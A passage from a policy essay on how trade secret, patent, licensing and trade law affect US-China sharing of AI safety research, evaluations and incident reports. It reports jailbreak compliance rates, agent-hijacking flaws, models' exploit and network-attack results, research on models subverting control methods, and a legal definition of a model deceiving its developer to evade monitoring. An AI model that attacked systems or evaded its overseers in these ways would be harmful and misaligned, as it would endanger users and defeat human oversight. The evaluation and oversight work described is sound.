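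Arrow added that the paradox would disappear if the seller could keep property rights in the use of the information. The buyer could then inspect the method freely but would have to pay to use it. He doubted that any law could achieve this completely, because using information productively reveals at least part of it and employees carry it from firm to firm. It is also hard to define an item of information and tell it apart from similar ones, a problem a court would face in comparing two laboratories' training methods.

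A seller can partly solve this problem by asking for a nondisclosure agreement or filing a patent application before it discloses the method. Another partial solution is to have an independent tester confirm that the method works, so that the buyer pays for a proven result without seeing the details.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes a technical solution in which the seller and buyer each delegate their decisions to AI agents running in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that outsiders cannot inspect or alter. The buyer's agent can examine the whole invention and decide whether to pay. In the paper's economic model, this can eliminate the problem if the hardware is secure enough for the invention's value. If the invention is worth more than the hardware can protect, disclosing part of it is still better than disclosing none. The agents may make mistakes, but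 limits on what they can spend and accept preserve most of the benefit. The arrangement does less to stop leaks after the sale, when the buyer's engineers need the method itself. A Chinese buyer might also distrust American hardware.

A company that gives its method away doesn't have to negotiate a price. Arrow's analysis supports doing this with information that already exists, because copying it costs almost nothing, so society gains most when everyone can use it. But inventors who expected no reward would have less reason to invent. That objection matters less for safety research that governments and charities fund.

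A trade secret can keep its legal protection after a confidential disclosure, but the disclosure puts it at risk. The size of the risk depends on the remedy available if the recipient breaks its promise of confidentiality.

### The sharing calculation

A simple inequality shows how much the remedy matters. A laboratory shares a method if

d × H > p × (1 − r) × L

- d is the reduction in the probability of a serious accident.
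- H is the harm that the accident would do to the laboratory.
- p is the probability that valuable know-how leaks.
- L is the laboratory's loss if it does.
- r is the share of that loss that it could recover at law.

These figures are invented for illustration. If sharing the method reduces the probability of an accident by 0.2 percentage points, and an accident would cost the laboratory $50 billion in lost business and liability, sharing is worth $100 million to the laboratory. If the probability of a leak is 10% and a leak would cost $2 billion, the expected loss is $200 million before any legal remedy. Legal remedies reduce that loss by a fraction r. The laboratory withholds the method at r = 0, is indifferent at r = 0.5, and shares it at r = 0.6, where the expected loss is $80 million.

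An r of 0.6 is hard to reach. To recover its loss, a laboratory must prove misappropriation, persuade the court to award the full amount, and collect the money. Suppose it has a 50% chance of winning, would be awarded 80% of its loss, and could collect half of the award. Then r is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 before legal fees, and the laboratory withholds its research. If the three figures were equal, each would have to be about 85% for r to reach 0.6. Given the problems of proof and enforcement between the two countries, most American laboratories would probably expect an r below 0.6 in China, but there is little public evidence of what AI companies recover in practice.

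The laboratory could also change the decision without better law. If it removed the most valuable details from the document and so cut the probability of a leak from 10% to 4%, the expected loss would be $80 million even with no legal remedy. The benefit of sharing is just as important and harder to estimate. If the method reduced the risk of an accident by only 0.1 percentage points, sharing would be worth $50 million, and the laboratory would need an r above 0.75 to justify sharing the full document.

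The laboratory also considers only the harm that it would suffer from an accident. An accident could injure millions of people who have no connection with the laboratory, so the laboratory may withhold a safety method that the public would want it to share.

### Losses that courts cannot repair

Legal remedies do not cover a loss of national advantage. If a leaked method helped the Chinese military, a court might compensate the American laboratory for lost sales, but the United States would not be a party to the case, and damages could not restore its lead. If the US government valued that lead at $5 billion, a 10% chance of losing it would be an expected loss of $500 million, even if trade secret law compensated the laboratory in full. A government that reasons this way will use export controls, however good Chinese courts become.

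The government would also count more of the benefit. If an accident would cost the whole country $500 billion, reducing its probability by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $1 billion, more than the combined expected losses of the government and the laboratory. A government could therefore favour sharing a method that its owner wanted to withhold. The decision would depend on the value of safety and of the national lead, and very little on r.

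A laboratory that shares safety findings can also lose its lead without leaking any know-how. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Haotian Ding (2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. The warning helps people defend themselves, but a competitor may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. (Ding, of Renmin University in Beijing, is not the former Google engineer.)

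In the model, the laboratory gains b from the warning, spends k on preparing it and loses K if the competitor accelerates, which happens with probability x. It issues the warning if k is no more than b − Kx. K is larger for a more advanced laboratory. If b is 10 and x is 0.4, a laboratory with a K of 5 will spend up to 8 on a warning, but one with a K of 15 will spend only up to 4. The laboratories that know most about dangerous capabilities are therefore the least likely to issue a warning.

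A competitor that reads a public warning and works faster has not misappropriated anything, so for this loss r is zero under any trade secret law. Paying laboratories to report also has a drawback, because within a certain range a larger reward produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to provoke a race. In Ding's model, however, if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also harm it, its voluntary warnings reduce that risk on balance. The model is theoretical, and Ding notes that public records do not show whether Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release schedule.

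### What firms publish anyway

Despite these incentives to withhold safety research, companies publish a fair amount of it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* announced a paper on an improved system for blocking harmful uses of Claude. Alibaba released a safety-trained model and its code with Alibaba AAIG's *Oyster-I* (2025), which describes an attempt to replace flat refusals with constructive answers. Google DeepMind made its tool for watermarking AI-generated text open source in October 2024, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Publishing can attract customers and researchers and persuade other companies to adopt the publisher's method as a standard.

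Rivals have also cooperated directly. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the two companies tested each other's publicly available models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. Both companies are American, so each could have sued the other in a court it knew. This fits the idea that good legal remedies encourage sharing, but a single case cannot show how much of the cooperation was due to the law and how much to their shared nationality.

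None of this shows how much the companies held back. A company can explain a safeguard in a paper but omit the training data, the settings and the failed attempts. Intellectual property is only one possible reason for these omissions. Companies may also withhold details because attackers could exploit them, or because of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust case can deter laboratories from working together on safety, even if that fear is unfounded. Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on this in 2024.

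Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exchange safety information under an agreement. Felstead lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A Chinese company that wanted the same information would face the antitrust problem as well as export controls and the laboratories' worries about their secrets.

### Whether the missing methods would have helped

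The claim that withheld research would have made the other side safer is the hardest to test, because outsiders do not know what the research contains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, provides the best evidence against it. More than a hundred people contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. It concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A company that ignores published safeguards is unlikely to become much safer if a rival sends it an unpublished one.

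For some problems, though, existing methods are not good enough. Users can remove most safeguards from an open-weight model fairly easily, and the Singapore Consensus describes careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove. If a laboratory in either country found a more durable method and kept it secret, developers in the other would go on releasing models that anyone could make dangerous. This would continue until someone else discovered the method.

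The contributors call research on managing AI risks an area of mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". They do not say which areas are sensitive. A durable safeguard for open-weight models might well count as sensitive intellectual property, because it could be valuable to any company that wanted to release its weights without enabling crime.

### Patents on safety methods

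A patent would let the inventor of such a safeguard publish it and still control its use. Chinese inventors already seek many AI patents. China granted 183,302 in 2023 and the United States 48,197, according to SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary from a Stanford research centre. WIPO's *Patent trends update in GenAI* (2026) counts more than 43,000 generative AI inventions published by China-based inventors in 2024 and 2025, more than in the previous ten years combined. Neither source counts safety methods separately, and the number of patents is a poor measure of their quality.

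Some of the applications concern safety. In January 2026 the Chinese security company Qihoo applied for a patent on a method by Sun, Si and colleagues (2026). A control module examines each prompt in layers and chooses how the model should respond, to avoid refusing too much or too little. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) filed an application in April for a Hangzhou company. Their system checks each reply before the user sees it, and improves its risk detection using the replies that fail. The Chinese patent office may still reject either application, but it published both on 12 May, long before the usual eighteen months had passed, so researchers anywhere can already read them.

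If the office granted Qihoo's patent, an American company would need a licence to run a chatbot that used the claimed method in China, but not in California. Qihoo might struggle to enforce the patent even in China, because outsiders can rarely see what determines which requests a model refuses.

Chinese law lets anyone use a patented invention for scientific research and experiment. The American exception for research is very narrow, and a federal appeals court held in 2002 that it does not protect research that furthers a university's ordinary business. A Beijing laboratory could therefore experiment with a safeguard patented in China without a licence, but a Stanford laboratory might need one to experiment with a safeguard patented in the United States. Both would need a licence to use the safeguard in a commercial product.

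A patent makes a safety method easier to study than secrecy would, but harder to use. The owner can remove that obstacle to use by offering licences or promising not to sue. OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) pledges to use the company's patents "only defensively", but the promise does not cover anyone who threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, helps others to do so, or engages in activities that harm the company or its users. The law firm MBHB argues in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) that these broad exceptions leave little of the promise intact. DeepSeek could hardly rely on it, since OpenAI has accused DeepSeek employees of harvesting the outputs of its models. Courts also have little experience with such promises. The first judicial analysis of a patent pledge came in a British case between Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech, according to *OpenAI's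 patent pledge*, a legal study that applies the ruling to OpenAI.

### Open licences and the tools that cross the border

An open-source licence gives a foreign developer more legal certainty. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many AI developers use, permits anyone to copy, change and sell the code. It also licenses any of the contributors' patents that the code necessarily uses, but a user who sues, claiming that the code infringes a patent, loses that patent licence. The MIT licence permits the same uses of the code but does not mention patents. Arrow's paradox does not arise with open-source code because anyone can inspect it before deciding whether to use it, and nobody has to pay.

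Organisations in each country use safety tools from the other on such terms. DeepSeek tested the safety of its R1 model with a collection of hostile prompts that Anthropic had published under the MIT licence. It also used HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Researchers at American universities and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco helped develop HarmBench.

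American researchers, in turn, rely on Chinese models. In 2025 researchers led by Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. They showed this in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a version of Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights other researchers could download and examine under the Apache licence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, said in July 2026 that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

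Some licences are more restrictive. Peking University researchers published BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers that people had labelled as safe or harmful. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used it to test WildGuard, a tool that detects harmful prompts and replies. But the BeaverTails licence forbids commercial use, so an American company would need the owners' permission to train a product's safeguards on the data.

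## Safety evaluations: access to models, methods and results

An outside evaluator needs a model to test, a method for testing it, and permission to publish the results. Licences and terms of service determine who can use a model. Many test questions are kept private because of trade secrecy and national security concerns. Confidentiality agreements often restrict what the evaluator may publish.

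CAISI can download most leading Chinese models and test them as it likes, but Chinese evaluators have less access to the strongest American models. Those models are closed, and their developers restrict use from China, citing distillation among their reasons.

### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found DeepSeek behind in performance, cost and security. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Two months later CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release.

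CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains how such a test works. Z.AI released the model's weights on 16 June, and CAISI published its report three weeks later. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own servers and never used Z.AI's online service. To check its set-up, it reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that required building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. However, no publicly known attack for hijacking AI agents worked on it.

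Z.AI (Zhipu) is on the US Entity List. The listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models, but an American university that found a dangerous flaw in GLM-5.2 might need a licence to tell Z.AI about it privately so that the company could fix it before it became public.

The latest published test of a Chinese model appears to be *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July and last revised on 12 August. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report two weeks earlier had scored GLM-5.2 at 21%. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

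The institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result is weak evidence of how K3 would do against a well-protected company. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

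The institutes ran only a few tests on K3, which they attributed to how it was hosted. They published their first results four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so they were probably using an online version. UK AISI planned to run the same tests on K3 as it had on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro once it could get the weights. Moonshot has since released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

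### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese organisations have tested American models too, but with less freedom. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk analysis that covered Chinese models and closed models from American developers. It applied a framework the laboratory had written with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The analysis sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for seven kinds of risk, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and self-replication. No model reached a red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks.

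Concordia then launched a monitoring platform in November 2025. Its first report covered 50 models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe. The report combined scores for dangerous abilities with scores for safeguards, so a very capable model with strong safeguards could rank as less risky than a weaker model with poor ones.

Both organisations reached the closed American models through programming interfaces, as paying customers do, apparently without a special agreement with the developers. It is unclear whether they connected directly or through an intermediary. OpenAI began blocking such connections from China in July 2024, though Microsoft kept offering OpenAI's models to some Chinese business customers from data centres elsewhere. Since September 2025, Anthropic's ban on sales to China has also covered majority-Chinese-owned companies in other countries. A Shanghai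 tester who used Claude through a reseller would therefore probably breach Anthropic's terms, even if the work was for safety.

An ordinary account also limits what a tester can measure. CAISI tested the hacking abilities of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, which only the developers could arrange. A Chinese tester who gave the public versions the same tasks would mostly learn how well the safeguards worked.

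Chinese evaluators may be unable to get any access to the newest American models. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to about 150 organisations in 15 countries so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that none was Chinese and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In mid-July the US government was still limiting the later Mythos 5 to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave Chinese access out of the official talks because the idea is politically toxic in Washington.

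Chinese testers can freely download American open-weight models, such as the gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in 2025. But these are much weaker than the closed models that most need safety testing.

Chinese developers publish safety results less often than major American developers, which usually release a safety report with a new flagship model, though few outsiders can check it. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of those models had results at or before launch. The developers may have run more tests privately, but outsiders mostly have to rely on tests like CAISI's.

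### Possible limits on open weights

CAISI's freedom to test Chinese developers' models depends on those developers continuing to release weights, and the US and Chinese governments have both considered measures that could affect these releases. China's proposed export controls could require a licence for the next release of a top model.

A joint report published by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November compares Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually paid carriers to remove. The report warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave. It recommends tracking where Chinese models are running, penalizing illicit extraction and setting lasting rules with allies, among other measures, but its headline recommendations do not include a ban.

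The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, according to a Chinese translation of its report on the site Huxiu. Testers would need immediate access to the model to meet that deadline.

An American ban on using Chinese models would probably exempt CAISI, but could cut off the university researchers who rely on them. If China stopped its developers from publishing weights, CAISI would have to test through an account that the developer could close, as Shanghai AI Laboratory does now. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the United States not to use the safety talks to press China on open models, since Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry.

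### Keeping the questions secret

CAISI publishes its scores but withholds some of its questions. In PortBench, a programming test that CAISI has never released, a model has to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. Z.AI had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. The gap was wider on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. One possible reason is that developers train on material from public tests, though the two tests also measure somewhat different skills.

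Because of this secrecy, Z.AI can't check CAISI's marking or see which tasks its model failed. Trade secret law has little to do with the secrecy, since CAISI does not sell its tests and would want to keep the questions from leaking even if the law didn't protect them. CAISI also has a security reason to withhold its 30 hacking requests and its biological questions.

Public tools are easier to share. CAISI used Inspect, an open-source testing platform from UK AISI, to run ExploitBench, a benchmark developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. A laboratory in Beijing can download both and repeat the test.

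*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what else to share. It concerns the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that does not include China. (CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute.) Thurnherr sorts each kind of information into one of three groups, based on whether it might belong to a company and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security.

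| Treatment | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, risk forecasts, test results for models already on the market |
| Withhold from the network, but perhaps share with a close ally | Results for unreleased models, access to those models, companies' cyber incident reports, model weights and other company secrets |

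Results from testing an unreleased model belong in the most restricted group. Once the model is on sale, the institutes can consider sharing them, because rivals can then study the model themselves and would learn less from the results.

Thurnherr's main worry about company secrets is that if the institutes passed on too much, developers could stop cooperating wherever no law forced them to. Sharing with China would increase both that worry and the fear of leaks. American officials would probably treat much of the middle group as secret. The first group would change least, because it contains little that a company could own.

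### What evaluators inside companies see and publish

CAISI needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Developers can benefit from this access. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report.

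The nonprofit evaluator METR has had the deepest access that a company has described publicly. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes the computing power used in training, unreleased models' scores and forecasts for a future model.

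METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

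Anthropic still drew criticism despite the redactions. METR read a private version of the company's risk report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Both versions could be accurate, but the public one would have left readers less concerned.

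The information that Anthropic redacted resembles a trade secret, but stronger trade secret law in China would not have led Anthropic to publish it, because Google and OpenAI would also have read the report. Stronger law might matter if Anthropic considered showing the evidence to a Chinese evaluator in confidence, though a court still could not undo the acceleration that Anthropic says it fears.

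Redaction is not always so heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions marked in the text. METR was assessing whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Evidence on that question is probably less useful to a competitor than figures on how fast a laboratory's research is progressing.

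Anthropic made the arrangement longer-term in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic gives METR's staff employee-like access and relies on them to report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company cannot veto those conclusions, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

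OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

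Two of the evaluators have published their terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on OpenAI's premises, of the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month, six-person project on whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI had placed on its work, and soon used it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that this might prevent a definite finding.

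| Evaluator and company | Length | Company's control over publication | Evaluator's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | 11 weeks | Could redact anything not public | Could say what kinds of evidence were missing |
| METR at Anthropic, since October | No end date announced | Can require certain redactions | Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 4 months | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Can explain the limits on its access |
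| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Published its working conditions in advance |

A Chinese evaluator is unlikely to get terms like these soon. American companies are still negotiating how much to show American nonprofits, even though they could sue those nonprofits in American courts. Chinese officials can read METR's conclusions, but they have no way to check them and may not trust an American organisation that works in Anthropic's offices.

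### Trade rules on source code

Governments could also compel disclosure, but some trade agreements forbid them to demand a program's source code as a condition of letting a foreign company sell it. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada extends this ban to algorithms expressed in the code. The CPTPP, a trade pact among mostly Pacific countries, has a narrower ban that covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

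An exception in the North American clause lets regulators and courts demand code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as they guard against unauthorised disclosure. Critics of such clauses worry that "specific" rules out routine checks. A regulator investigating one accident could probably ask for the code, but a rule that every AI developer must submit its code before launch would be harder to defend. A regulator that wanted to pass the code to a counterpart abroad would also need the counterpart to promise confidentiality, as medicines regulators already do for each other.

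Neither clause is binding between the United States and China. The United States left the CPTPP's predecessor in 2017, and China applied to join the CPTPP in 2021 but is not a member. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting source code clauses in World Trade Organization talks, to leave itself room to regulate technology companies. The Phase One agreement does bind both countries and forbids them from pressuring each other's companies to transfer technology.

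These clauses would matter little to most safety evaluations even if they did apply. They restrict government demands, so a company may still share its code voluntarily. Evaluators also rarely need source code, because they can run the model with either an account or the weights. It is unsettled whether weights count as source code or as an algorithm expressed in it.

### Testing inside a secure enclave

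A technical arrangement could let each side keep its secrets. A secure enclave is another name for the trusted execution environment in the proposal for selling inventions through AI agents. Even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change what is inside it. Suppose an evaluator in Beijing has 200 multiple-choice questions about dangerous pathogens and wants to put them to a closed American model. The test could go as follows:

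1. The evaluator and the developer agree on a short program that loads the model, asks the questions, marks the answers and outputs only the total score. Both read the program and record its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code.
2. They start the program in the enclave. The chip produces a certificate containing the program's fingerprint and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Both sides check that the fingerprint is the one they recorded.
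3. The developer encrypts its weights, and the evaluator encrypts its questions and answer key. Each sends its decryption key only to the enclave that passed the check.
4. The program decrypts everything inside the enclave and runs the test.
5. The program releases a signed score, say 64 out of 200, and deletes the rest.

The program hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. The score reveals very little, since it has only 201 possible values and so carries at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7, bits of information. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits each, take up 8 trillion bits. If the program released the model's full answers instead, the evaluator would learn much more, and the developer would again have to worry about distillation.

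An enclave reduces p, the probability of a leak in the earlier sharing calculation. That makes it useful between two countries where r, the share of a loss that a court would restore, is low.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. The trial showed that an evaluator could test a model without seeing the model itself or showing the developer the test questions. But the trial used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and test data that was not sensitive, so nobody had much reason to attack the system. In 2025 researchers at Cambridge University built a similar prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. Neither project tested a frontier model whose developer could lose billions of dollars if it leaked.

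The hardware is also open to attack. In October 2025 academics showed that a person with physical access to a server could extract secrets from the main Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A developer that kept the server in its own building might therefore be able to read the questions, while keeping it in Beijing would put the weights at risk. The two sides could put the server in a third country and guard it together, but the Chinese side would still have to trust certificates signed with an American manufacturer's key.

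The certificate also does not prove that the model in the enclave is the one that customers use. A developer could submit a more cautious version for the test. The evaluator could guard against this by having the enclave record a fingerprint of the weights, but would then need a way to check that the weights on the developer's commercial servers have the same fingerprint.

Enclaves suit fixed sets of questions better than open-ended testing. In the simulated network attack that UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3, a model may use up to 100 million tokens as it runs tools and reacts to what it finds. When the model fails, evaluators usually want to read the record to see whether it lacked the ability or the set-up was faulty. The developer might refuse to release that record because it would show in detail how the model works through a problem.

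## Incident data: what can be reported across the border

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is meant to carry warnings that AI agents have broken into somebody's computers. The two governments can spend months negotiating an evaluator's access to a model, but these warnings are useful only if they arrive quickly. So far the two sides have agreed on little except that the channel should exist.

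### The channel

The United States proposed the channel. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as asking in September for a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. In November he said that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he described it as a way for either government to report an incident involving its own models. The two descriptions differ slightly, since an incident can threaten national security without involving the reporting country's models.

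China has explained less, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) mentions only "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". On 28 September a journalist asked the foreign ministry whether China had adopted the narrower American approach to AI governance. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main forum, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

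A mistake by the American military shows why the definition matters. In spring 2026, an intelligence analyst used a chatbot that wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces had set out to board the ship before a senior analyst noticed the error. Wang Zhiyuan, a commentator on the Chinese site Huxiu, cites CNN's reporting on the case and argues that the two sides still disagree about who decides what counts as a serious threat. The United States might handle such a case through military crisis communications, which the two governments also agreed to speed up, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The obstacle to reporting it would be military secrecy rather than intellectual property.

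The threshold also determines the number of alerts. Wang cites CLTR, a British think tank, which counted 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026. Reporting all of them would mean about ten alerts a day.

The November meeting in Shenzhen left these questions open. Trump said he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent's account, as reported by AsiaOne, covered military decisions and did not mention the channel. As of early December, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or how the recipient should respond.

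Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would start with named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. They also point out that a direct line is useless if nobody answers, as when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

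The usual model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. It operates around the clock, exchanging short, formatted messages about arms control. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that the comparison is weak because governments control their own nuclear weapons, but companies build the most advanced AI. According to Stanciuc, the Americans had reportedly planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information, but the published September text gives companies no role.

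### What Washington would know

A government can report only the incidents it knows about. Al-Sayed points out that federal regulation of AI is light and that some recent hacks became known only because the companies involved reported them. No general federal law requires a developer to tell the government that it has lost control of a model.

California has a narrower duty. Its SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

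- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The Act sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

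The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description that need not explain the cause, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

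SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but it has no such exemption for incident reports. California protects the reports by exempting them from public records requests. State officials may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets. The law does not list foreign governments as recipients. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary without names or trade secrets, which Chinese officials will be able to read.

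Federal law is stricter about cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial attacks within 72 hours. An AI developer would have to report only if CISA's rule counted it as such an operator. A company must report required details even if they are trade secrets, but reporting them does not waive trade secret protection. The Act lets federal bodies use the reports and does not mention foreign governments.

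Companies listed on American stock exchanges must also publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. They may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper their response.

### What Beijing would know

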